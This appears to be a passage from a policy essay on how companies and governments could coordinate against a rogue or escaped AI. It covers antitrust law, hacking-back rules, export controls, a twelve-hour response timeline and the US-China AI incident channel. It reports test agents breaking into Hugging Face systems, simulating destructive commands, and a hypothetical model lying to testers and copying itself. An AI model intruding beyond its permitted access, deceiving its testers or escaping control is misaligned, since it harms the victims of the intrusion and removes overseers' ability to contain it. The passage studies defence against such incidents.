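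Few countries have a body like AISI, and a Chinese developer might not regard a British government institute as neutral. But the incident shows that a tester with access to several companies' models can notice a problem, contact the victims and inform all the developers without first persuading competitors to share their records.

### If there had been no owner

OpenAI helped the response in ways that no one could have if the intruder had been a rogue AI with no owner. It had the full record of what the agents did and the stolen logins that connected the two investigations. It could also stop the models themselves. By July 23 it had reported that nearly all models in the family involved were shut down, and on July 25 it stopped training the main one. A rogue AI running on rented or stolen computers would have no operator to do this. Hugging Face could have closed the hole in its own defences,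 but the intruder would have moved on to other targets.

The intruder's behavior also made the defenders' work easier. The agents' goal was to pass a test, and they showed no sign of trying to survive after that. They were careful in some ways. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that they only simulated destructive commands on the company's cloud systems. Most of their actions failed. An AI trying to stay hidden would probably have taken fewer conspicuous risks, and might have used its access to read what the defenders were writing about it.

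OpenAI and Hugging Face also had good reasons to get along. They are hardly direct competitors, OpenAI was a customer, and both are American companies. OpenAI could apologise, offer help and pay for some of the damage. If a rogue AI had no owner, its victims would have to share those costs among themselves, and each would have some reason to wait for the others. Attribution would also be harder, because a failed search for an owner might mean that the AI had none or that its owner was hiding. The second possibility would keep governments suspicious of each other.

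The July incidents are fairly good evidence of how victims detect an AI intruder and warn the public, since Hugging Face did both before it had any help from the AI's owner. They are much weaker evidence of whether rivals would hunt down copies that nobody owns. Friendly companies with a cooperative owner took a week to discover that they were investigating the same thing, so rivals with no owner to ask would probably take longer.

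### Lending competitors a strong model

Some developers had started to share defensive capability before the July incidents. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use models that it considers too good at hacking for general release. The aim is to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers with similar models exploit them. The launch partners included Apple and Cisco, as well as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop their own models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the programme as invitation-only and adds that Mythos 5 comes without the safety filters built into Fable 5. A defender with that access might not have run into the refusals that Hugging Face did.

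Anthropic gave competitors access to its best hacking model, though relative-gains theory would lead us to expect it to keep the model from them. One reason is that Anthropic's own products run on software and cloud services that these companies maintain, so flaws in them affect Anthropic too. More importantly, Anthropic kept control of the model. Partners send requests and get answers, and Anthropic can see how they use the model and cut off their access. They gain better security and learn something about what the model can do, but they can't copy it directly.

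That control is also a weakness, because in an emergency a partner could lose access through a dispute with Anthropic, an outage or an order from the US government. OpenAI, probably Anthropic's closest rival, wasn't among the launch partners. It has its own access programme, so the two companies have been building separate groups of defenders, with some overlap.

Critics later complained that few of the flaws found through Glasswing had been fixed. We would expect this from the earlier distinction between kinds of shared defence. Finding a flaw is close to a best-shot task, but somebody must then write a repair, check that it breaks nothing and persuade users to install it. Much of the world's software depends on small teams of volunteers, who can't suddenly handle many more reports. Lending them a model that writes repairs would help, but they would still have to review its work, and after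 July they have good reason to be careful about code from AI agents.

Until the flaws are repaired, their unpublished details are dangerous, because a rogue AI that stole them from Anthropic or a maintainer could use them to attack much of the world's software. Sharing a strong model for defence therefore reduces the danger only if the partners also share the dull and expensive work of getting the flaws fixed.

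### What competitors kept to themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, giving AI developers a place to exchange safety information. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This agreement is a good start for joint defence, since the members know whom to call and have settled some of the rules.

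Distillation, or training on a competitor's outputs, tested how far AI developers would cooperate. It is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and American developers have repeatedly accused Chinese ones of doing it. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Conditions for cooperation were nearly ideal. The Forum's members had a common opponent, and each had only part of the evidence, because a customer banned by one company can open an account with the next. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Forum, but that uncertainty about antitrust law limited the sharing.

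Besides legal fears, competition for customers may be another reason for the limits. The obvious countermeasures, such as stricter identity checks or showing less of a model's reasoning, annoy honest customers. If only one developer adopts them, some of its customers will leave for another. A joint decision would solve that problem, but competition law exists to prevent that sort of agreement. A search for a rogue AI would raise the same issue if it required every cloud company to ask new customers for more identification on the same day.

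I think the Forum's members would talk more freely about an escaped AI that was attacking hospitals than about distillation, which is a commercial threat as well as a security threat. But the early signs of a rogue AI could look much like distillation or ordinary fraud, with large numbers of accounts, false names and an unusual pattern of requests. Companies that share little about this kind of activity could miss those signs.

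The Forum's membership is another limit. No Chinese developer belongs to it, which rules out Z.ai and the companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Elon Musk's xAI and Hugging Face are also outside. Hugging Face discovered the July intruder, so even perfect cooperation among the members would not have included the company that saw it first. A warning service would need a much broader membership than a group that negotiates common safety standards, and it could have one, because receiving a warning doesn't require access to anybody's secrets.

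### A standards body of their own

After the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three leading American developers, began working on something more formal, a standards body for AI safety. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were discussing it before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

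By the end of the month, the project was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight and then planned to set up the body themselves. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

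Their model is FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine its members or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA's work. A voluntary AI body would lack both compulsory membership and government supervision. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models, perhaps at a lower price because it no longer paid for the audits.

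The body could still help with joint defence. Three committed developers might be enough to lead the others to protect themselves, as in the earlier example. Large customers and insurers could strengthen the effect by dealing only with developers that meet the standard. Auditors who regularly inspect all three would also know what normal behaviour looks like in each, so they might recognise a shared problem sooner than any one company could.

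A standard that required tests before a model's release would have done little about the July incidents, because they happened during testing and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. A standard that required each company to report escapes quickly, and to name a contact who answers at any hour, would directly address that week of confusion. Companies could also agree on this more easily than on how fast AI should advance. Ideally, developers outside the founding three could use the same contacts without joining, because the next intruder may come from one of those developers.

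### Secrets that affect everyone

Rivals might also have to decide together what to do with a dangerous discovery. Suppose models at two competing American developers found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords. The companies could agree to tell their government, restrict access to the findings and stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

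An agreement between the two companies to keep their findings secret would be a good sign, since either could win scientific credit by publishing alone and force the other to follow. But this is one of the easier kinds of cooperation. Each company would protect its own findings and would only need to trust the other not to publish first, and neither would have to let the other inspect its work.

The secret might not last, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. People outside the two companies could soon find the same weaknesses, and so could a rogue AI.

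The two companies could keep their own models from exploiting the weaknesses, but they couldn't repair the world's encryption alone. Banks, phone makers and governments would have to replace the weak encryption, and many of them are in countries that American intelligence agencies spy on. An agency might prefer that some of those countries learn of the problem late. A rogue AI that could read encrypted messages would threaten both the United States and China, so delaying the warning to Beijing could leave both countries less able to organise a defence.

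## Law: what competing developers may do together

Whether competing developers may legally respond together to an escaped AI depends on what they plan to do. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and other laws restrict breaking into computers, exporting technology and passing on secrets. American law matters most because the leading developers are American.

### When competitors agree

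Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts use tests to decide which ones are illegal.

Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, a court first looks for an agreement. A company hasn't made one if it switches off its own model because it fears the model. Ten companies that each make the same decision separately haven't broken section 1 either, even if they were watching each other.

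If there is an agreement, courts usually apply one of two tests. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are normally illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without considering their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They sometimes apply the rule of reason even to restrictions on output. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football, because teams must agree on some rules before they have a game to sell.

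Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and the Court refused to consider whether one industry was an exception. If two AI developers agreed to withdraw a product because competition had made it dangerous, they would be making much the same argument.

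Developers would do better to argue that their agreement improves what they sell. If they warn each other about a flaw, for example, each can offer customers a more secure model. Felstead (2026) adds in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might be more sympathetic to a pause if the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company might still face years of litigation.

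The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Suppose two developers jointly switch off a service for a week, and customers lose $100 million. If the developers' lawyers estimate a 10% chance of losing in court, the expected damages are $30 million, before legal fees. Given that risk, an executive who isn't sure the rogue AI is real might well wait before agreeing to a shutdown.

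### From a warning to a shutdown

The table sorts possible defensive steps by their antitrust risk in the United States. The ratings are approximate and draw mainly on *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a survey by a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk.

| Step | Risk | What could raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company suspends its own model independently | Very low | Evidence of a private understanding |
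| Companies exchange attackers' network addresses | Low | Adding customer lists or business plans |
| Companies exchange reports of escapes and near misses | Low | Revealing release dates |
| Companies test each other's models | Low to moderate | Using unreleased models |
| Companies pool computing power for a search | Low to moderate | Agreeing to sell less of it to customers |
| Companies write a common safety standard | Moderate | Shutting out smaller competitors |
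| Companies let one auditor's findings halt work at all of them | Fairly high | Giving the auditor wide discretion |
| Companies agree to delay or withdraw products | High | Having no time limit or specific danger |

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building safety models together would probably survive the rule of reason. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They left out unreleased models, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators. A rogue AI might well be an unreleased model, like the system mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

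Agreements to pause are much riskier. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stop work on it, tell the other developers, and resume only after fixing the problem. The others would pause work on similar models. Felstead compares four versions of this proposal. If each company pauses voluntarily under public pressure, there is little risk because the companies have no agreement. If the companies sign a contract to pause, a court may treat it as an illegal restriction on output. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. If a law requires the pause, complying with it doesn't violate antitrust law.

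Promises, notifications and inspections are the obvious ways for rivals in an assurance game to become confident in each other. Felstead points out that a plaintiff could use these same measures to prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. Antitrust law therefore discourages the assurances that rivals need most, at least when the joint action involves withholding a product.

A judge would probably distinguish a three-day suspension of one model that is helping an intruder from an industry-wide pause. Closing the intruder's accounts should be legally safer still, because each cloud company can do that under its own contracts. The legal risk returns if the cloud companies agree to refuse all service to a developer whose models keep escaping. That developer could call the agreement a boycott, and might be right if the cloud companies sell competing models.

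### Why lawyers hesitate

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They included a "safety zone" for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. The leading AI developers would have been too large for that zone, but the guidelines also explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, calling them outdated, and offered no replacement.

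In February 2026, the agencies asked for public comments on new guidelines. RAND and several other organisations urged them to cover work on AI security. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the agencies had still issued nothing on AI after Congress began considering a bill on the subject in July.

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter* about a specific plan. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intention and doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The process often takes months, according to Just Security. In March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days, but a rogue AI could spread a long way even in that time.

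The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers more protection for joint research. It guarantees that courts will judge the research under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the agencies can limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. In the earlier example, that would cut the expected damages from $30 million to $10 million. But the guarantee applies to people carrying out a contract, so two engineers comparing logs over the phone may not qualify. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it wouldn't cover the joint shutdown in that example.

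It is hard to tell how much cooperation these uncertainties prevent. A Just Security article reports that, off the record, employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns for the lack of cooperation. The head of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that such concerns have kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. But the article was written by people who helped develop a proposal for an antitrust exemption, and a company that would rather keep its information private has a reason to blame the law. The article also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries limit cooperation.

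### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies had similar worries about sharing information on hackers. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of such information. Their statement reassured companies about the two agencies but couldn't prevent private or state lawsuits. Congress went further in December 2015 by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

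The Act exempts private companies from antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate an attack. It doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of plans for future competition. Just Security suggests that the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but made the law far clearer.

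A rogue AI that breaks into computers is a cybersecurity threat whoever built it, so the Act should cover sharing a list of the addresses it is using. The Act probably wouldn't cover a report that an unreleased model lied to its testers and tried to copy itself, if the model never threatened a computer system. Felstead sees some merit in reading the Act to include some safety research, but a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on that. Developers might therefore get clear protection for sharing information only once a dangerous model has started to attack computer systems.

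The Act is also temporary, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Congress renewed it in February 2026, but only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company relying on it after that date has to check whether Congress has renewed it again. Roll Call reports that a draft AI bill would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035, but that political objections have helped to hold up a long renewal. If the Act lapses, exchanging addresses doesn't automatically become illegal, but companies lose their guaranteed defence.

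Legal protection doesn't guarantee that companies will share information. Most participants left the government's free threat feed while the exemption was in force. An exemption for AI might similarly remove a legal reason not to share but leave the commercial ones.

### A bill for AI

On July 23, 2026, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a bill modelled on the 2015 Act. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would cover six kinds of risk:

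- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing, distilling or weaponising AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- AI substantially helping someone to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- AI seriously disrupting critical infrastructure
- AI substantially reducing the ability of people responsible for it to oversee, contain or disable it
- AI improving itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
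- outsiders gaining unauthorised access to AI that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries

The fourth risk is very close to loss of control. The bill covers the *potential* for such a loss, including during training and testing, so developers could discuss a model that tried to avoid shutdown without waiting for it to escape. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, describes the bill as filling a gap, because current law protects companies that share information about cyber threats but not those that share information about AI threats.

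The bill would protect companies that exchange information and assistance, including software, hardware, data and staff. This protection would cover a shared search using pooled computing power. The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, if the companies first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. It sets no waiting period, so in principle two developers could switch off their models immediately after sending the notice.

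The companies would have to prove it more likely than not that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk. An action still counts as "exclusively" for that purpose if only an insubstantial part of it serves another. Rivals could find this difficult to prove. If a joint shutdown costs one company twice as much as the other, a plaintiff will suggest that the company that lost less wanted that result. The exemption is a defence, so it wouldn't stop anyone from suing, and a company might win only after long and expensive proceedings.

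Companies that receive information would need reasonable internal controls to prevent its use for other purposes. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a joint action likely to increase the covered risks overall, such as a badly planned shutdown that disabled the defenders' own AI systems.

An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, required notice to the FTC as well. It removed the protection if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. Under the July bill, if the companies have proved their defence, the Attorney General has to show in court that the action would increase the risks. The July bill therefore gives companies that need to act quickly more dependable protection, but makes that protection harder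 for the government to control.

The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* shows the Senate version with the Judiciary Committee. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* records five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors in the House, but no action there since the bill was introduced. Congress took 20 months to turn the agencies' statement on cybersecurity into an Act. The agencies have not yet issued an equivalent statement for AI.

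### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that competitors would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, and that government mediation would help. Two days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

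In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on September 18, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs say the alleged slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and a court order against it.

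The plaintiffs object to competitors settling safety matters among themselves, but not to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That distinction is reasonable, and they don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. But the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that reasoning, companies may decide it is safer not to ask whether a joint response would be legal.

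These are only allegations so far. The companies can reply that statements by several executives in favour of caution do not amount to an agreement. Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* in early October that no court had certified the case as a class action, so it wasn't yet proceeding on behalf of all subscribers.

Federal officials were suspicious too. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had warned AI companies about improper information-sharing and collaboration. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, had opposed withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, but Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption.

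The administration responded to the request by accusing the companies of "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted to make it harder for competitors to catch up. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as one for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver. The breadth matters because the companies lead the market and would gain if everyone else had to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also dismiss the call for an exemption as a ruse, but they want a structure for safety talks.

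For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, and a third warned that Congress might write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and didn't publish a count of their answers, so the results are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

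The experts were considering a general slowdown, which is much harder to justify than an emergency response to an AI that is attacking hospitals. Guidance would probably be enough for warnings and joint tests, which are mostly legal already. For an agreed shutdown, companies would need a statute or a binding government order, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could ignore guidance.

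A binding order would also partly answer the critics, since officials would choose which products to withdraw. An informal request would not give the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it legal. If three developers switched off their models together because a White House official phoned and asked them to, all three might therefore be exposed to lawsuits.

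### Other people's computers

Even a complete antitrust exemption wouldn't let developers pursue a rogue AI into other people's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access most computers without authorisation, and has no general exception for victims who strike back. Members of Congress proposed one in 2017 and 2019, but it didn't pass. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't permit such break-ins either, because its definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that breaks into or substantially harms an outsider's system without consent. A company whose AI agent broke in on its own initiative would have a weak defence, since the company had deployed the agent.

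There are good reasons for this rule. Intruders often work through innocent people's computers, so a company that strikes back may damage a school or a clinic. Companies would blame the wrong party more often if dozens of them were striking back at once. They could also attack each other's search tools by accident, and a rogue AI could provoke such a fight by making one company's tools look like part of the intrusion.

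Authorisation can come from the computer's owner or from a court. In April 2021, the FBI used a warrant to remove hackers' back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States without asking the owners first. This is a promising model for removing copies of a rogue AI, but the FBI deleted only the back doors and left other malware in place. It also acted weeks after the attacks became public, and courts would have to work much faster against an AI that can copy itself in minutes.

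### Borders and secrets

Export controls restrict what a developer can send abroad. They can apply even inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national may count as exporting it. The rules on hacking technology exempt information needed to respond to a cyber incident, but not the hacking tools themselves. A developer could therefore more easily tell a foreign hospital how an intruder works than send it a program to attack the intruder. The government can also impose new controls on a whole model, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

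If an intelligence agency gives a developer classified evidence of a rogue AI, the developer can't pass it on to a competitor whose staff lack security clearance unless the agency releases a version that reveals less. Privacy law and customer contracts also limit what cloud companies can say about the people who use their servers. The companies can often remove names and message contents before sharing data, but doing this safely for thousands of accounts may take several hours.

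European competition law applies to agreements that affect European markets, even if the companies are American. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It makes an exception for those that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition. Companies have to prove that their agreement qualifies. Fines for violations can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. The American bill wouldn't change these rules.

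The European Commission can quickly reassure companies that they may cooperate in an emergency. In April 2020, it sent drug makers a letter approving cooperation to prevent shortages of hospital medicines during the pandemic. A similar letter about rogue AI would be more useful if the Commission wrote it before an emergency, when it could consult American officials to avoid giving developers conflicting instructions.

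### The first twelve hours

Suppose a copy of an unreleased model escapes from A, an American developer whose main competitor is B. The copy rents computers from one American and one German cloud company and hijacks 2,000 office computers in the United States. The table shows one possible response and who would have to approve each step under current law.

| Hours since discovery | Step | Whose permission |
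|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A searches its logs and closes its compromised accounts | A's managers |
| 1–2 | A sends the intruder's addresses to B and both cloud companies | A's managers, after staff remove customers' personal details |
| 2–3 | The cloud companies stop the machines the AI rented | Each company's managers, if its contracts allow it |
| 3–5 | A shows B's engineers how the model behaves | A's managers, and possibly export officials if some of the engineers are foreign nationals |
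| 4–6 | B lends A staff and computing power | Both companies' managers, with lawyers keeping prices and release plans out of the talks |
| 5–9 | Investigators remove copies from the office computers | Each owner, or a judge |
| 8–10 | A and B suspend similar models for three days | Each company's managers if they decide separately, or the government if it orders both to do so |
| 10–12 | A warns a Chinese developer | A's managers for published facts, and possibly export officials for technical details |

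The companies can take most of the early steps without asking any authority, as long as their managers can be reached and their lawyers have prepared. Delays arise when the AI is on computers that none of the companies owns. Even if 95% of the office computers' owners agreed to a cleanup within hours, 100 machines would still be infected, and one could be enough for the AI to start spreading again. A warrant could cover the remaining American machines, but an American judge can't authorise a cleanup in Germany.

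The joint suspension is the other difficult step. A could suspend its own model, publish its reasons and leave B to decide for itself. That would normally involve no agreement, but the plaintiffs in *Buist* treat such a public exchange as an offer and an acceptance. B's lawyers would therefore want a record of B's own reasons, such as test results showing that its model has the same weakness. B could have that evidence in time only if it had tested its model before the emergency or A had explained the weakness clearly in the first few hours.

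If the 2026 bill became law, A and B could agree on the suspension openly after sending a notice to the Justice Department. They could draft the notice in advance and fill in the details on the day they send it.

Companies and governments could prepare other permissions beforehand. Cloud contracts could allow a provider to freeze suspect machines immediately and give the customer a quick appeal. Software companies could ask business customers to agree in advance to emergency removal of a rogue AI. Prosecutors could keep a draft warrant ready, and export officials could approve a list of facts that developers may send to foreign competitors without a licence.

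## Arrangements between states for a rogue AI emergency

Companies can warn each other, but only a government can order a search of every data centre in its country, or assure a foreign army that the search isn't an attack. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an *incident channel* through which each can warn the other of a serious AI incident. They have published very little about how it would work.

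### What Washington and Beijing agreed

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted to manage security risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president, mainly because of who had staffed it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two governments then went more than two years without official talks.

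Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea in May 2026. The next talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, each government published its own version of what they had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

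| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

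"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference may be harmless, but in an emergency an official could argue that an escaped copy of an ordinary open-weight model isn't a "super intelligence incident" and needn't be reported.

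US Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols covering runaway AI agents as well as non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. So a rogue AI is clearly one of the dangers the Americans have in mind for the channel. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. The governments also haven't published a deadline for sending alerts. They may have settled some of this privately, but a developer that discovers an escape can't plan around unpublished rules.

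The choice of officials could matter a lot, because Bessent negotiates on trade as well as AI. The current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and if it collapses, the people who know each other best may stop meeting. The two armed forces are also due to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI attacked a power grid, Washington might send its message on one line while the Chinese officials who needed it were watching the other.

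Private companies have no announced role. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), the researcher Manoj Harjani doubts that the governments would use the system effectively and calls private involvement a missing element. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, the useful evidence was in two companies' records, so a government official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to send until one of those companies contacted the government.

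### The talks in November

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he linked this work to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week.

Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. These positions are compatible with a warning line between the two countries, but not with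 a worldwide treaty.

Bessent announced the main result on November 20. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

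The governments don't appear to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, or any rules for the channel. On November 24, Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as scheduled for that month. The specialists may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced their meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

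The military understanding could help or hinder joint defence. A rule that a person must approve any attack makes it harder for a rogue AI to provoke automatic retaliation. But if the rule also covers defensive steps, such as cutting a military network off from the internet, it could slow the response to an intruder that spreads within minutes.

### Older ways to send bad news

Governments have built warning systems for nuclear war, nuclear accidents and epidemics, usually after a crisis in which information arrived too late. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Soviet officials told other countries nothing for more than two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. China took about three months to report the first SARS cases of 2002 to the WHO.

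| Arrangement | What triggers a message | Deadline | Duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | An emergency, which the agreement doesn't define | None for sending, prompt delivery to the leader once it arrives | None |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A radioactive release that could endanger another country | "Forthwith" | Send further data and answer questions |
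| International Health Regulations, in force since 2007 | "Yes" to at least two of four questions about an outbreak | 24 hours after assessing it | Keep reporting, and reply to the WHO's questions |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | An "incident", with no published definition | None published | None published |

The Washington-Moscow hotline is the closest match, since it also connects two rivals and does not define which events call for its use. But its agreement specified the equipment, the cable route and a radio backup, and operators sent test messages every hour. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave leaders time to think and a written record.

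The hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful in June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about 20 messages during the war between Israel and its neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards it. A government hunting a rogue AI would have similar moves to explain, because a sudden burst of activity by its cyber forces could look like preparation for an attack. Unlike Johnson, though, it might also have something embarrassing to admit.

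In 1971, the two countries also agreed to report any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The weapon's owner had to try to make it harmless. Replacing "nuclear weapon" with "escaped AI system" would give a reasonable first draft of a rule for the AI channel.

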